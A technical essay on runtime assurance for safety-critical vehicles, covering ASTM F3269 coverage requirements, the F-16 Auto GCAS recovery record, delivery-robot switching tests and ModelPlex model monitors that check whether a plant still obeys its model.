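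ASTM warns that dynamic bounds and thresholds may be imprecise and may need a safety margin. As general advice, it says designers "should" choose margins so that the system does not violate its boundaries. It also recommends keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate, which the designers specify and which limits how large the margins can be. Nagarajan and colleagues write that it is up to the applicant to allow for sufficient margins. They drew a diagram of such margins but left it out of the draft standard because they considered it part of the risk assessment.

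### Coverage

The clearest link between the standard and the recovery region is *coverage*, the set of operating points at which the runtime assurance system works. For each recovery function i, designers compute the set D_RFi of all points at which they can assure, at design time, that it keeps the larger system safe or restores the lost function. For each monitor j, they compute the set D_Mj of points at which it can detect misbehaviour. The coverage is

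D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Suppose a pull-up works at airspeeds from 20 to 60 m/s, a parachute works from 0 to 25 m/s, and the only monitor is reliable from 15 to 50 m/s. The two recovery functions together cover 0 to 60 m/s, but the system covers only 15 to 50 m/s because it also needs a reliable monitor.

ASTM F3269 requires determining the coverage and using the system only inside it. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a designer who finds a gap in the coverage must either develop another monitor or recovery function or prohibit operation there.

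This is a strong requirement, and a designer who tries to meet it in full will compute something close to the recovery regions that Lyapunov functions and reachability analysis provide. If the aircraft later changes, the stored set D_RFi will no longer match the true one.

Whether designers notice a gap in recovery coverage depends on the variables they use to describe an operating point. If they use only airspeed and height, an aircraft with a weakened elevator is at the same point as an intact one, so it appears to be covered. Nagarajan and colleagues let designers choose the variables, and give as one example control authority, the amount of force the controls can exert. Adding this variable puts the weakened aircraft at a different point, which may have no recovery function.

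For example, if the cart's coverage is defined by position and velocity alone, it is always the whole ellipse. If the actuator's effectiveness θ is added as a third coordinate, the Lyapunov proof covers the ellipse only when θ is above 0.604, so a cart at θ = 0.5 is outside coverage wherever it is on the track.

The extra coordinate helps during operation only if the system can measure it, and control authority is harder to measure than airspeed. Before take-off, an operator can obey the rule against operating outside coverage by refusing to fly an overloaded aircraft, but an aircraft whose elevator weakens in flight has already left the coverage and can't go back. ASTM treats operation outside coverage as beyond the scope of the practice.

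### Dynamic consistency

The standard requires the input manager to check all data for *dynamic consistency*, which ASTM defines as checking independently measured variables against each other "using known models of behavior". This check is meant to find bad data, not to test premise 6, the accuracy of the plant model.

The standard's examples of input checks are modest. In one, a magnetometer reports heading as a 32-bit number, which could take billions of values, and the input manager marks anything outside 0 to 360 degrees as invalid. Others check for communication errors, such as incorrect parity or an invalid message frame. These checks are useful, but they would not detect a change in the aircraft itself, such as the loss of half a wing.

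A more thorough designer could also check that the sink rate equals the rate at which height is falling, and that upward acceleration reduces it accordingly. This check would not detect the aircraft that pulls up at 7 m/s² instead of 10. Its accelerometer shows 7 m/s², its sink rate falls by 7 m/s every second, and its altimeter agrees with both. The data are consistent because these relations hold for any moving object, regardless of how strongly it should respond to a command.

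To detect the error, the designer would need to include the command and a model of the response. The model would predict 10 m/s² for a full pull-up, while the sensors show 7. With the interfaces ASTM lists, the input manager receives the complex function's commands only in designs that monitor those commands directly, so in other designs the engineers would have to supply them separately.

Designers would also have to decide how to interpret a mismatch between the sensors and the model. The input manager separates valid data from invalid data, so it would naturally mark an accelerometer reading that disagrees with the model as invalid. If the plant has changed, the reading is right and the model is wrong, and the system would discard the evidence of its own error. Independent sensors can prevent that mistake. If three of them agree with each other and disagree with the model, a changed plant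 is a better explanation than three simultaneous sensor faults. A model monitor relies on that inference, but a designer can satisfy the definition of dynamic consistency without using it.

### What an assurance level certifies

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that runtime assurance components must have the same assurance level as the function they protect. If that function requires level A, the most demanding level in civil aviation, so do the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. The recovery function of a safety-critical aircraft system is therefore developed very carefully, which may make this concern about a single number seem excessive.

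An assurance level, however, describes how rigorously engineers developed a component. ASTM defines "assured" as having sufficient evidence that the component meets "an acceptable level of rigor". Cofer summarises the aviation software standard DO-178C as a demonstration that software implements its requirements and nothing else. If the requirement is for the pull-up to begin 70 m above the minimum height, level A software will begin it there every time. The aircraft in the timing example goes 9 m too low even with flawless software, and a higher assurance level would not correct the error.

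Cofer's own demonstration uses both a proof and a model. His team protected a neural network that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Several monitors use different methods (satellite navigation, conventional computer vision and inertial sensors) to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line. The team used formal specifications to generate the logic that selects a monitor and orders the aircraft to slow down or halt, along with a proof that this logic is correct. The system's data also include braking profiles, presumably to predict where the aircraft would stop.

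The team tested it with a deliberately badly trained network, such as one trained only on morning images that then had to steer in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened. Both the redundancy and the test addressed errors in perception and in the network. If the brakes are weaker than their profile indicates, three good position estimates don't help, and neither does a correct proof about the logic that uses the profile.

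Aviation engineers can fairly reply that nobody in the field claims software assurance is the whole safety argument. Verification establishes that a product meets its requirements, and validation establishes that the requirements are right. ASTM calls for both in the specification of the larger system, and refers designers to ARP4754A and ARP4761, established guidelines for aircraft development and safety assessment. On this view, the figure of 10 m/s² is an assumption behind a requirement, and engineers should challenge it in review, compare it with flight data and test it at the highest permitted weight. F3269 describes an architecture, and establishing the lift of a wing falls outside the natural scope of such a document.

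The reply is right about where the responsibility lies, but this also means that an outsider can learn little about the model from compliance with the architecture. None of the 32 numbered requirements in the 2021 edition explicitly requires evidence that the plant model is accurate. The requirement to determine coverage comes nearest, since a designer can't honestly assure a recovery at an operating point without some reason to trust the prediction. A regulator has to look for that reason in the validation records and the safety assessment.

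*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a NASA report written to inform the FAA, is more explicit. It recommends that domain experts validate the requirements and assumptions from which engineers derive a monitor's specification. It also calls for engineers to verify that the recovery function is correct and safe from any viable system state at the moment it takes over, and for a check that the operating conditions assumed during its development are consistent with those in which it will have to work. A team that followed these recommendations would have to ask how heavy the aircraft may be and whether it can still pull up at 10 m/s² at that weight.

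Validation of this kind can catch an error that exists before the aircraft enters service. It is less likely to catch one that arises later through wear, ice or damage, because the tests cover only the aircraft's condition at the time. Designers who foresee such conditions can include them in the assessment, and then either accept a threshold that suits the worst case or give the monitor a more detailed model.

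With the second choice, every effect added to the plant model gives engineers more to verify at level A. Brat and Pai say a trustworthy runtime assurance scheme should be simpler to specify and validate than the system it observes, and Cofer wonders whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than a neural network.

Brat and Pai recommend, but do not require, that run-time monitoring include the assurance arguments where possible. Their recommendation concerns arguments that the monitor's software correctly implements its specification, so a designer would have to extend it to the plant. For the aircraft in the example, this would mean checking in flight that a full pull-up gives at least 10 m/s².

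## What happened when recovery models met real vehicles

US Air Force F-16 fighters carry a system that performs a pull-up like the one in the last example. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot and steers the aircraft away from the ground. Hobbs and colleagues treat it as a runtime assurance system with a human as the advanced controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and ended the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, which the aircraft would have hit in little more than three seconds at the average rate of that descent.

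### Predicting the pull-up

In *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, Suplisson (2015) explains that the system always performs the same recovery, rolling to wings level and then pulling up at 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The software predicts the path of this recovery and compares it with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path would cut into the buffer, the system starts the recovery at the last moment. It therefore needs no stored recovery region. Like the online methods described earlier, it uses a plant model to check whether the aircraft can still recover from its current state.

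For an idealised pull-up, the prediction is a short formula. Let V be the speed, γ the angle of the dive below the horizon, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the load factor, which is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight. If the wings are already level, the speed stays constant and the full load factor is available at once, the height lost is

h = (V²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

At 400 knots (206 m/s) in a 45-degree dive, the aircraft loses 305 m of altitude if it pulls 5 g and 402 m if it pulls only 4 g.

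A wing produces less lift at lower speeds, so the available load factor falls as the aircraft slows. Suplisson reports that Auto GCAS allows for this by varying the available load factor between 5 g and 2 g. She discusses weight and drag for an older F-16 system from the mid-1980s, which only warned the pilot. That system added up the height the aircraft would lose during the pilot's reaction, the roll and the pull-up, using weight and drag to calculate the loss during the pull-up. Bombs and fuel tanks under the wings would affect such a calculation by changing both weight and drag.

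An error in weight matters most when the wings are close to their limit. The student's aircraft had been turning at nearly 9 g, so at that speed its wings could produce enough lift for a 5-g pull-up even if it were about 80% heavier than modelled. At a speed where only 2 g is available, an extra 10% of weight reduces the load factor to 1.82, and the aircraft loses 19% more height recovering from a 45-degree dive.

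A recovery that uses only part of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability is therefore less sensitive to model error. The US Navy's terrain warning system, which leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot, also has some reserve at low speeds. According to Suplisson, it assumes a 5-g pull-up at high speed but only 80% of the maximum sustainable load factor at lower speeds. If lift is the limit, the aircraft could be 25% heavier than modelled and still achieve the assumed low-speed pull-up.

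### How early pilots will accept a recovery

A larger safety buffer would protect against more model error, but pilots would not accept it. Auto GCAS has three design criteria, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and avoid ground collisions. Suplisson explains that avoiding collisions comes last because the system can't do it unless it reliably makes the situation better and lets pilots do their work. If it takes over while an alert pilot still has time to recover, the pilot may turn it off. Navy pilots routinely disabled an earlier warning system before take-off because of its false alarms.

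Engineers used flight tests to find the earliest acceptable moment for an automatic recovery. They measured it in *time available*, which is zero at the last moment when the planned recovery would still clear the terrain. Between January and October 1997, several test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base triggered the recovery themselves at progressively lower altitudes, for as long as they felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety after each one. The dividing line between a nuisance and an acceptable recovery was 1.5 seconds, so Auto GCAS may take over only after the time available drops below that.

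The system's margin is therefore at most 1.5 seconds, a limit set by what pilots will tolerate. The amount of model error this margin can absorb depends on the dive. The table applies the pull-up formula to an aircraft at 400 knots over flat ground and assumes that the recovery begins at the earliest permitted moment, with no extra terrain buffer.

| Dive angle | Height lost in a 5-g pull-up | Height lost in 1.5 s of diving | Weakest pull-up that still clears the ground |
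|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 16 m | 54 m | 1.9 g |
| 45° | 305 m | 218 m | 3.3 g |
| 80° | 811 m | 304 m | 3.8 g |

The pull-up could lose more than half its strength in the shallow dive and still work, but only about a quarter in the steepest one, although the margin in seconds is the same. Starting later or rolling slowly reduces this tolerance further.

The Navy's warning system avoids needless interventions in another way, by predicting two escape paths. In one, the aircraft rolls level and pulls up, and in the other it pulls at its current bank angle. The system warns only when neither path clears the terrain. The second recovery option delays the intervention without requiring the aircraft to pull harder than the model predicts.

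### Saves and crashes

Engineers tested early versions of Auto GCAS on an F-16 research aircraft. Suplisson reports 118 flights between June 1991 and January 1993. In some of them, an automated bombing system flew attacks that would have taken the aircraft below its minimum clearance after weapon release. The recovery kept it above that limit each time. The tests included minimum heights as low as 50 feet but covered only part of the F-16's flight envelope.

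The recovery system first saved an aircraft in 1995, during later test flying, when an undetected failure caused the automated bombing system to begin a 5-g barrel roll towards the ground from 500 feet. Sha and colleagues designed Simplex for this situation, in which the advanced controller is faulty but the aircraft behaves as expected.

The Air Force began fitting the production system to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, the first during a steep strafing attack. When the system had saved four pilots, the squadron that had tested it was still testing fixes for problems found in the field, according to the magazine.

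More recent counts differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated. Neither count appears to include the F-22, for which EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports three further saves, including that of a disoriented pilot over Alaska in June 2020.

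These saves matter because flight into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents. That figure is a developer's estimate of how many accidents the system could prevent, not the success rate of actual recoveries.

A count of successful recoveries doesn't give the success rate, because it leaves out the failures. Even if the system had attempted exactly 12 recoveries and all had succeeded, the evidence would be weak, because a system that failed one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

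The saves described above also involved aircraft that could still fly as their designers expected. The emergencies arose because a pilot blacked out, became disoriented or pulled out of an attack too late, or because the bombing software failed. Lockheed Martin describes the purpose of Auto GCAS as preventing pilots from crashing an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The record is therefore good evidence that the recovery works when premise 6 is true, but it provides almost no evidence about recovery in an aircraft whose flight behavior has changed.

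Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an F-16 that crashed in South Korea had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. In less than 30 seconds, essential systems began to fail, including Auto GCAS and the inertial navigation system, which displays heading and attitude. Investigators could not determine what caused the electrical failure. Because Auto GCAS was no longer available to predict a recovery, a more accurate plant model would have made no difference.

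The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Facts and Statement of Opinion* on a fatal crash in April 2018 describes an accident closer to the kind Auto GCAS is meant to prevent. The pilot blacked out during a Split-S, a half-roll followed by a descending half-loop. The aircraft hit the ground 57 degrees nose down and banked at 89 degrees, so it had not completed a roll to wings level. Whether or not Auto GCAS was active, the crash therefore does not show that a pull-up after a completed roll was weaker than predicted. The board's finding on the cause concerns the pilot's loss of consciousness, which by itself is not evidence for or against the recovery model.

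The engineers behind Auto GCAS allowed for error in its predictions. In the slide presentation *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog describe a system that attaches uncertainties to both the predicted escape path and the predicted terrain, and checks the integrity of the data before commanding a recovery. They trace the ASTM standard to this line of work, which began with fighters and moved on to small unmanned aircraft.

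### Physical tests of the delivery robot

Unlike the fighter record, the delivery robot tests by Jäger and colleagues include a count of failures as well as successes. The robot steers by turning its wheels at different speeds and can travel at up to 1.5 m/s. The limit of 1 m from the path represents the space it has on a pavement. In the main physical tests, it drove round circles with radii of 5, 2 and about 1.1 m while the software injected faults at random. Jäger and colleagues tested the slow recovery controller, the fast one and a design that could use both, and varied how far ahead the switching logic predicted. The table gives their combined results across all three designs and circles.

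| Prediction | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 56% |
| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 62% |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 2% |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0% |

The small margin in the ideal simulation makes the failures at one cycle of delay less surprising. When the simulator used the same equations as the recovery regions, the worst run came within 1.8 cm of the limit. A robot heading away from the path at 30 degrees and 1 m/s moves 1.8 cm sideways in less than 0.04 seconds, so a delay shorter than one control cycle would use up the whole margin.

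The physical failures were much larger than 1.8 cm, though. On the smallest circle, the robot ended up as far as 11.4 m from its path, about ten times the circle's radius. A short delay alone does not carry a robot that far. More likely, a small error at handover left the robot outside the region where the recovery controller was sure to work, and the controller could not bring it back promptly.

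Predicting five cycles ahead instead of one made the deviations smaller but did not reduce the share of interventions that ended in a violation. Going from five cycles to ten, an extra quarter of a second, cut that share from 62% to 2%. If safety depends so steeply on the margin, a setting that works today may not work on slippery pavement or with worn motors. Jäger and colleagues did not test how much either condition would change the number of cycles needed.

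The results also show that a margin tuned in simulation may be inadequate on hardware. In the simulator with wheel slip, the two-controller design with a ten-cycle prediction intervened 28 times in ten runs on a wavy path and stayed within 0.894 m. The physical robot broke the limit with the same prediction. The paper concludes that the simulations confirmed the approach was safe and that physical deployment revealed the need for a margin, but the simulator with wheel slip had already revealed it.

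The three violations at ten cycles all occurred when the system switched from the slow recovery controller to the fast one in the middle of a recovery. The published algorithm may explain why. If a faulty advanced controller is steering the robot off its path, a longer prediction places the robot closer to danger, so the handover happens earlier. If the slow recovery controller is steering it back, a longer prediction places it closer to the path. The system can then switch to the fast controller because the predicted state is in that controller's region, even though the robot is still outside it. A longer prediction would therefore make the handover safer but the later switch between recovery controllers riskier.

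Jäger and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and the two-controller design stayed within 0.58 m at fifteen cycles, possibly because the earlier handover left enough room to tolerate a premature change of controller. A direct remedy would be to use separate prediction times for the two decisions, or to require the robot's measured state to be in the fast controller's region before the change.

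Finally, the robot drove an urban test track under a neural network that had learned to imitate a human driver. Jäger and colleagues set the prediction to 12 cycles because 10 had proved too few. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path, and the recovery controllers took over three times, for about a second at most. (These figures leave out activations at the start and end of the track, which the researchers attribute to jumps in the path.)

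This is a good result for the network but a weak test of the margin. Three recoveries are too few to establish much, and 12 cycles was not one of the settings in the circle tests. A competent network also rarely brings the robot to the edge of the recovery region.

### The limits of a tuned margin

At fifteen cycles, the robot completed 70 interventions without a violation. That is much stronger evidence than three recoveries, but a system that fails in one of every 25 interventions on average would still get through 70 without failing about 6% of the time. This calculation assumes that the interventions were independent and that future ones will resemble them. The tests used one robot, three circles and one kind of injected fault.

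There is some merit to the objection that all engineering depends on tests of this kind, and that a margin proven on paper is worth less than one that has worked on the actual machine. The paper proof for the robot was correct, but the robot still left its path. The fifteen-cycle margin has no proof, but it kept the robot within 0.7 m, so it is the better choice for the safety of anyone walking beside the robot.

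Engineers can't tell which changes the tuned margin covers. If a proof states an error bound, they can check whether the error stays within it under a new load or on a new surface, and if it does, the guarantee holds. The fifteen-cycle setting has no such bound. It compensates for slip, delay and acceleration limits together, in unknown proportions, so an engineer who halves the actuator delay or doubles the load can't calculate a new setting and has to repeat the tests.

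Aircraft designers have the same difficulty when they move a recovery to another type of aircraft. Suplisson argues that the roll and 5-g pull-up doesn't suit transports, tankers and bombers, which climb poorly and may do better to turn away from a mountain. The 1.5-second figure is for the F-16, but she notes that nobody knows the nuisance limit for any military heavy aircraft, and that each type would need its own series of flight tests to find it.

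Her own recoveries for heavy aircraft exist only in simulation. The model treats the aircraft as a single point and assumes that commands take full effect immediately and that speed stays constant. The first two assumptions are reasonable for comparing escape routes, but the robot's designers made similar ones, and their handovers came too late on hardware. A timing margin calculated from such a model would need physical testing before anyone relied on it.

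Neither the counts of saved aircraft nor the robot tests measure how often a wrong plant model causes recoveries to fail in normal use. The aircraft counts leave out failures, and the robot's faults were deliberate and much more frequent than they would be on a delivery round. To measure that rate, engineers would have to record the predicted and actual paths of every recovery, including the successful ones, since a pull-up with height to spare can hide a bad prediction. Hook and Skoog's outline of a ground collision avoidance system already includes a recording function, so engineers would mainly need to store the prediction with the measured flight path.

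## Checking during operation whether the plant still obeys the model

Engineers can compare predicted and actual recoveries after a flight to see how good their plant model was. An onboard computer can make the same comparison during the flight, when the result might still help the aircraft.

Ordinary Simplex switching logic checks whether the present state is recoverable according to the plant model, but not whether the plant is still moving as the model predicts. The car whose brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 8 passes this check until the handover, because the check assumes 8 m/s². A *model monitor* would compare the measured loss of speed with the predicted one.

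### ModelPlex

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such a monitor from the safety proof itself. They start with a *hybrid program*, a short formal description of the controller's permitted choices and the plant's physics. In their running example, a controller regulates the flow into and out of a water tank:

1. The controller chooses a net flow f between −1 and (m − x)/ε litres per second, where x is the present level, m the maximum level, and ε the longest time until the next decision.
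2. The level changes at the rate f until the next decision, and never falls below zero.
3. The program repeats.

The upper limit on f is the flow that would just fill the tank by the next decision. A theorem prover confirms that every run of this program keeps the level between 0 and m.

Mitsch and Platzer then use the prover again, to find out when the program could have produced two given consecutive measurements. The prover reduces this question to plain arithmetic before the system starts operating. If x⁺ is the level measured t seconds after x, the conditions are

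−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
x⁺ = x + f·t
x ≥ 0,  x⁺ ≥ 0,  0 ≤ t ≤ ε

The *controller monitor* checks the limits on f before the command reaches the valves. The model monitor checks all the conditions once the next measurement arrives. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9.4 litres and the controller sets the flow once a second. The controller monitor rejects a flow of 0.8 litres per second, because the limit is 0.6, and accepts 0.5. One second later the level should be 9.9 litres. If the sensor reads 9.95, the model monitor raises an alarm.

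A simpler monitor that checked only whether the level is below 10 litres would raise the alarm after the tank had overflowed, as Mitsch and Platzer point out.

ModelPlex's main theorem is that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the model monitor, then every measured state is safe. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts this with Simplex monitors, which check the safety of the controls but not compliance with the whole model. The safety proof for Simplex assumes premise 6 (the plant behaves as modelled) without testing it. ModelPlex improves on this by testing each step the plant takes, but only after the step is over, so any claim about the next step still depends on premise 6.

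*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs to executable controllers and ran the monitors on commodity robot hardware. According to the paper, safety then depends only on whether the physical model is faithful, which the monitors check at runtime.

### Uncertain sensors and disturbed actuators

On a real tank, the equation x⁺ = x + f·t would almost never hold exactly, so the monitor would raise alarms continually. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) therefore allows for bounded errors in actuators and sensors.

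For an actuator, the designer states how far the actual effect may differ from the command. The monitor then checks whether an effect within that range could have produced the next state. If the level is 9.4 litres and the real flow may differ from the commanded flow by 0.1 litres per second, a command of 0.5 is consistent with any level from 9.8 to 10 litres one second later. The safety proof has to cover the same range, so 0.5 becomes the highest flow the controller may command at 9.4 litres.

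Because sensor readings contain error, the monitor checks whether some true values near the two readings fit the model. This preserves safety provided that the sensor error never exceeds its stated bound and the controller chooses only commands that are safe for every true value consistent with the reading.

Comparing only consecutive readings can miss a slow drift. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft, which the model assumes is constant, with an error of at most 0.1. If the readings are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, each consecutive pair is compatible with a constant speed, but the whole series is not, because the first reading implies a speed of at most 0.6 and the last a speed of at least 0.7. To catch such drift, Mitsch and Platzer use a rolling estimate, which keeps only the range of true values that fits every reading so far and raises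 an alarm when no value fits.

### The theorem on model violations

The 2018 paper also proves that a fallback controller, acting as the recovery controller, can keep the plant in its invariant set after the controller monitor raises an alarm, provided the plant obeys the model during the next step. The system can discard the bad command before it has any physical effect and issue a permitted one instead.

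A model alarm is harder to deal with because the plant has already moved. Let A, B and C be three consecutive measured states. The theorem on model violations has these hypotheses:

1. A set J is invariant for the modelled plant under the modelled controller.
2. State A is in J, and the step from A to B passes the model monitor.
3. The step from B to C fails it.
4. The fallback controller acts in state B, and its command is one that the modelled controller could have chosen.
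5. The plant obeys the model during the step that follows this command.

The conclusion is that this step ends in J, where every state is safe.

The guarantee therefore applies to a step that starts from B, the last state that complied with the model. When the alarm sounds, the plant is in C, which the theorem does not cover. Mitsch and Platzer state this limitation when they write that such violations would be "recoverable in the model if the fallback were to interfere at the start". They then say that their theorems show how fallback control guarantees safety when a monitor condition fails, but for model violations this claims more than the theorem proves.

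In the tank example, B is 9.4 litres and C is 9.95. According to the theorem, the level would not have passed 10 litres if the fallback controller had shut the inlet at 9.4 litres and the tank had then obeyed the model, but that second has passed and the water is already in the tank.

By definition, an invariant set gives a guarantee from C if C is still in J and the plant obeys the model from then on. The system can check the first condition from the measurements, but a single alarm does not show whether the second will hold. The plant has just departed from the model, and it may well obey the model again after a gust of wind passes, but not after a valve has jammed open.

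### The delay before the alarm

Suppose the jammed valve lets in 1.2 litres per second instead of 0.5. The level then reaches 10.6 litres by the next measurement, so the tank overflows before the monitor can raise an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that a model monitor detects a deviation as soon as the measurements allow, but that the deviation may already have made the system unsafe.

The plant must therefore have some slack before anything goes wrong, roughly equal to the fastest possible deviation multiplied by the time until the fallback takes effect. If the inflow can exceed the command by 0.2 litres per second, and the system takes one second to detect the excess and another to shut the valve, the controller must always leave 0.4 litres more room than its plan requires.

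ModelPlex's third monitor, the *prediction monitor*, checks before a command takes effect whether any deviation from the model within a stated bound could carry the plant out of the invariant set before the next decision. If so, the fallback controller takes over before the plant leaves the set. The guarantee holds only if actual deviations stay within the bound. When designers can't state a bound, Mitsch and Platzer promise only that the fallback will reduce the danger as early as possible.

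Sensor error lengthens the delay. Suppose the car on the slippery road measures its speed to within 0.5 m/s and brakes from 20 m/s. In each 0.1-second cycle, it slows by 0.4 m/s less than predicted. This difference is smaller than the sensor error, so one cycle may not be enough to detect it.

- If the sensor happens to read exactly right, a monitor that compares only consecutive readings never raises an alarm, because two readings can differ from the prediction by up to 1 m/s through sensor error alone.
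- A rolling estimate raises an alarm after three cycles, when the gap reaches 1.2 m/s.
- If the sensor errors happen to hide the gap, the rolling estimate can need six cycles. The car travels over 11 m in that time.

Once this car is braking for the obstacle, even a perfect sensor would detect the error too late, so a useful alarm has to come earlier, during ordinary driving.

### Dynamics that normal operation never tests

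Ordinary driving may not reveal the error. Suppose the brakes deliver whatever deceleration the controller requests, up to 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a slippery one. If the advanced controller never requests more than 3 m/s², the car moves exactly the same way on both roads. No monitor that relies on the car's motion could tell the roads apart, even with perfect sensors, and every step passes the check.

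This is a general problem for Simplex, because recovery manoeuvres are usually more violent than normal operation and a good advanced controller keeps the plant away from states that require them. An F-16 in level flight pulls 1 g, so monitoring it there doesn't directly test how it behaves in a 5-g pull-up. The monitor can record thousands of hours in which the plant obeys the model without once observing the behaviour that premise 3, the invariance of the recovery region, depends on.

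Some model errors show up in gentle operation. The cart's weakened actuator delivers a fixed fraction θ of every command, so at θ = 0.3 even a small command produces visibly too little acceleration. Errors stay hidden when they are in a limit that normal operation never reaches, such as maximum grip.

Real tyres slip a little whenever they transmit force, which gives a slight warning before they reach the limit of grip. The amount of slip for a given force can vary with the surface, and some researchers have used this to estimate grip. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) reviews this work and finds that the estimates tend to be noisy and that the relation between slip and friction doesn't always hold across surfaces. It concludes that friction is only weakly observable until the tyre reaches its peak force.

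In *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data*, Goblirsch, Ruhland and colleagues (2025) simulated noisy data from a known tyre curve and fitted a standard tyre model to different parts of it. With data up to 8% slip, which covers the peak, the model fitted well up to that point. With data only up to 2% slip, it greatly overestimated the maximum force. According to their parameters, this tyre produces about 54% of its maximum force at 2% slip, so a driver could use half the available grip without producing enough data to estimate the rest well. Overestimating the maximum force is more dangerous than underestimating it, because it makes the recovery region too large.

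Engineers have several ways to get the missing information, each with a cost.

One approach is to count only the grip that the car has already used. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) takes the highest traction observed without slipping as its estimate of friction. For a car that has never braked harder than 3 m/s², this gives a lower bound, and a switching rule based on it would hand over very early. The bound is also valid only for the road where the car measured it. If the road turns icy, the estimate stays too high until the wheels slip.

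Another is to test the tyres deliberately. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) describes a system that applies extra torques to the wheels while following the driver's input, but only when the test can improve its estimate of peak friction. Such a test has to bring the tyres closer to their limit, which reduces the safety margin.

A car can also use friction estimates from other cars. Ojala's method selects the moments in recorded drives when the tyres slipped enough to reveal the friction limit, and estimates friction along the whole route. Connected cars could then warn those behind them. The method requires some car to have reached the limit first. Ojala validated it in simulation.

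An attacker can create a similar problem by falsifying measurements. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns learned controllers in mobile phone networks, constructs two different trajectories that produce identical measurements, so no monitor can distinguish them. Measuring the error rate doesn't help, because the errors aren't random.

### False alarms

A monitor sensitive enough to detect small deviations will also raise false alarms. Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors in simulations of 50 control cycles with random disturbances. With exact sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With uncertain sensors, the water tank monitor raised an alarm at about 7% of the steps that complied with the model, and about 6% of the steps it passed were violations. The monitor for a train controller raised false alarms at 2% of compliant steps and missed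 no violations.

Those rates are per step, so the chance of a false alarm grows quickly over a run. If false alarms were independent, about 97% of the tank's 50-step runs and about 64% of the train's would contain at least one. A system that handed over at every alarm would spend most of its time under recovery control.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) instead requires that, if the plant obeys the model, the probability of ever raising an alarm be at most α, however long the run. Among monitors that meet this requirement, it looks for those that react quickly to a real change.

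*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies a similar limit to barrier certificates that a neural network has learned. It also lets designers make early false alarms especially rare. The probability of a false alarm by step t is at most α·a^(−(K − t)), where K is the length of the run and the designer chooses a ≥ 1. With α = 5% and a = 1.02, the probability of a false alarm more than 100 steps before the end is below 0.7%. However, the monitor then needs more evidence to raise an alarm early in the run, so it takes longer to detect early failures.

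The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how the system responds to an alarm. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors for robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. After an alarm, the robot stops and restarts. In one set of tasks, the monitor detected 87.9% of failures, on average at step 133. Its target false-alarm rate was 5% and its actual rate was 7.25%, but restarting would have been worthwhile only at a rate below 1.01%.

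These monitors detect failing tasks rather than wrong plant models, and the calculation counts lost time but leaves out injuries. Many more false alarms are acceptable in a car, where a correct alarm can prevent a collision, than in a robot, where it saves a few seconds. Similar measurements for plant-model monitors appear to be scarce, although a safety case would need them. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* reports that Kaczmarek has shown how to calculate a bound on the risk of failure over a fixed period from a monitor's measured rates of false and missed alarms and the distribution of its delays.

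### What to do after an alarm

A model alarm, unlike every other alarm in the Simplex architecture, doesn't necessarily call for the recovery controller, because the proof behind that controller assumes an accurate model. Once the plant has deviated from the model, a handover may still be safe, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

The alarm removes the justification for leaving the advanced controller in command. The switching logic let that controller operate only because the recovery controller could rescue the plant, and there is no longer a proof that it can. With neither controller proven safe, engineers have to choose between them on other grounds.

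There is a good case for switching anyway. The recovery controller is usually simple and well tested, and nobody has verified the advanced controller on any model. Many deviations are brief, and the model may be accurate again by the next cycle. Recovery controllers also tolerate more model error than a sensitive monitor allows. A monitor that allowed a 10% error in the cart's acceleration would raise an alarm when θ fell below 0.9, but the Lyapunov proof holds down to 0.604, and no state in the ellipse leads to a collision until θ falls to about 0.43. Finally, some recovery actions help on almost any plant, as braking slows a car even when the brakes are weak.

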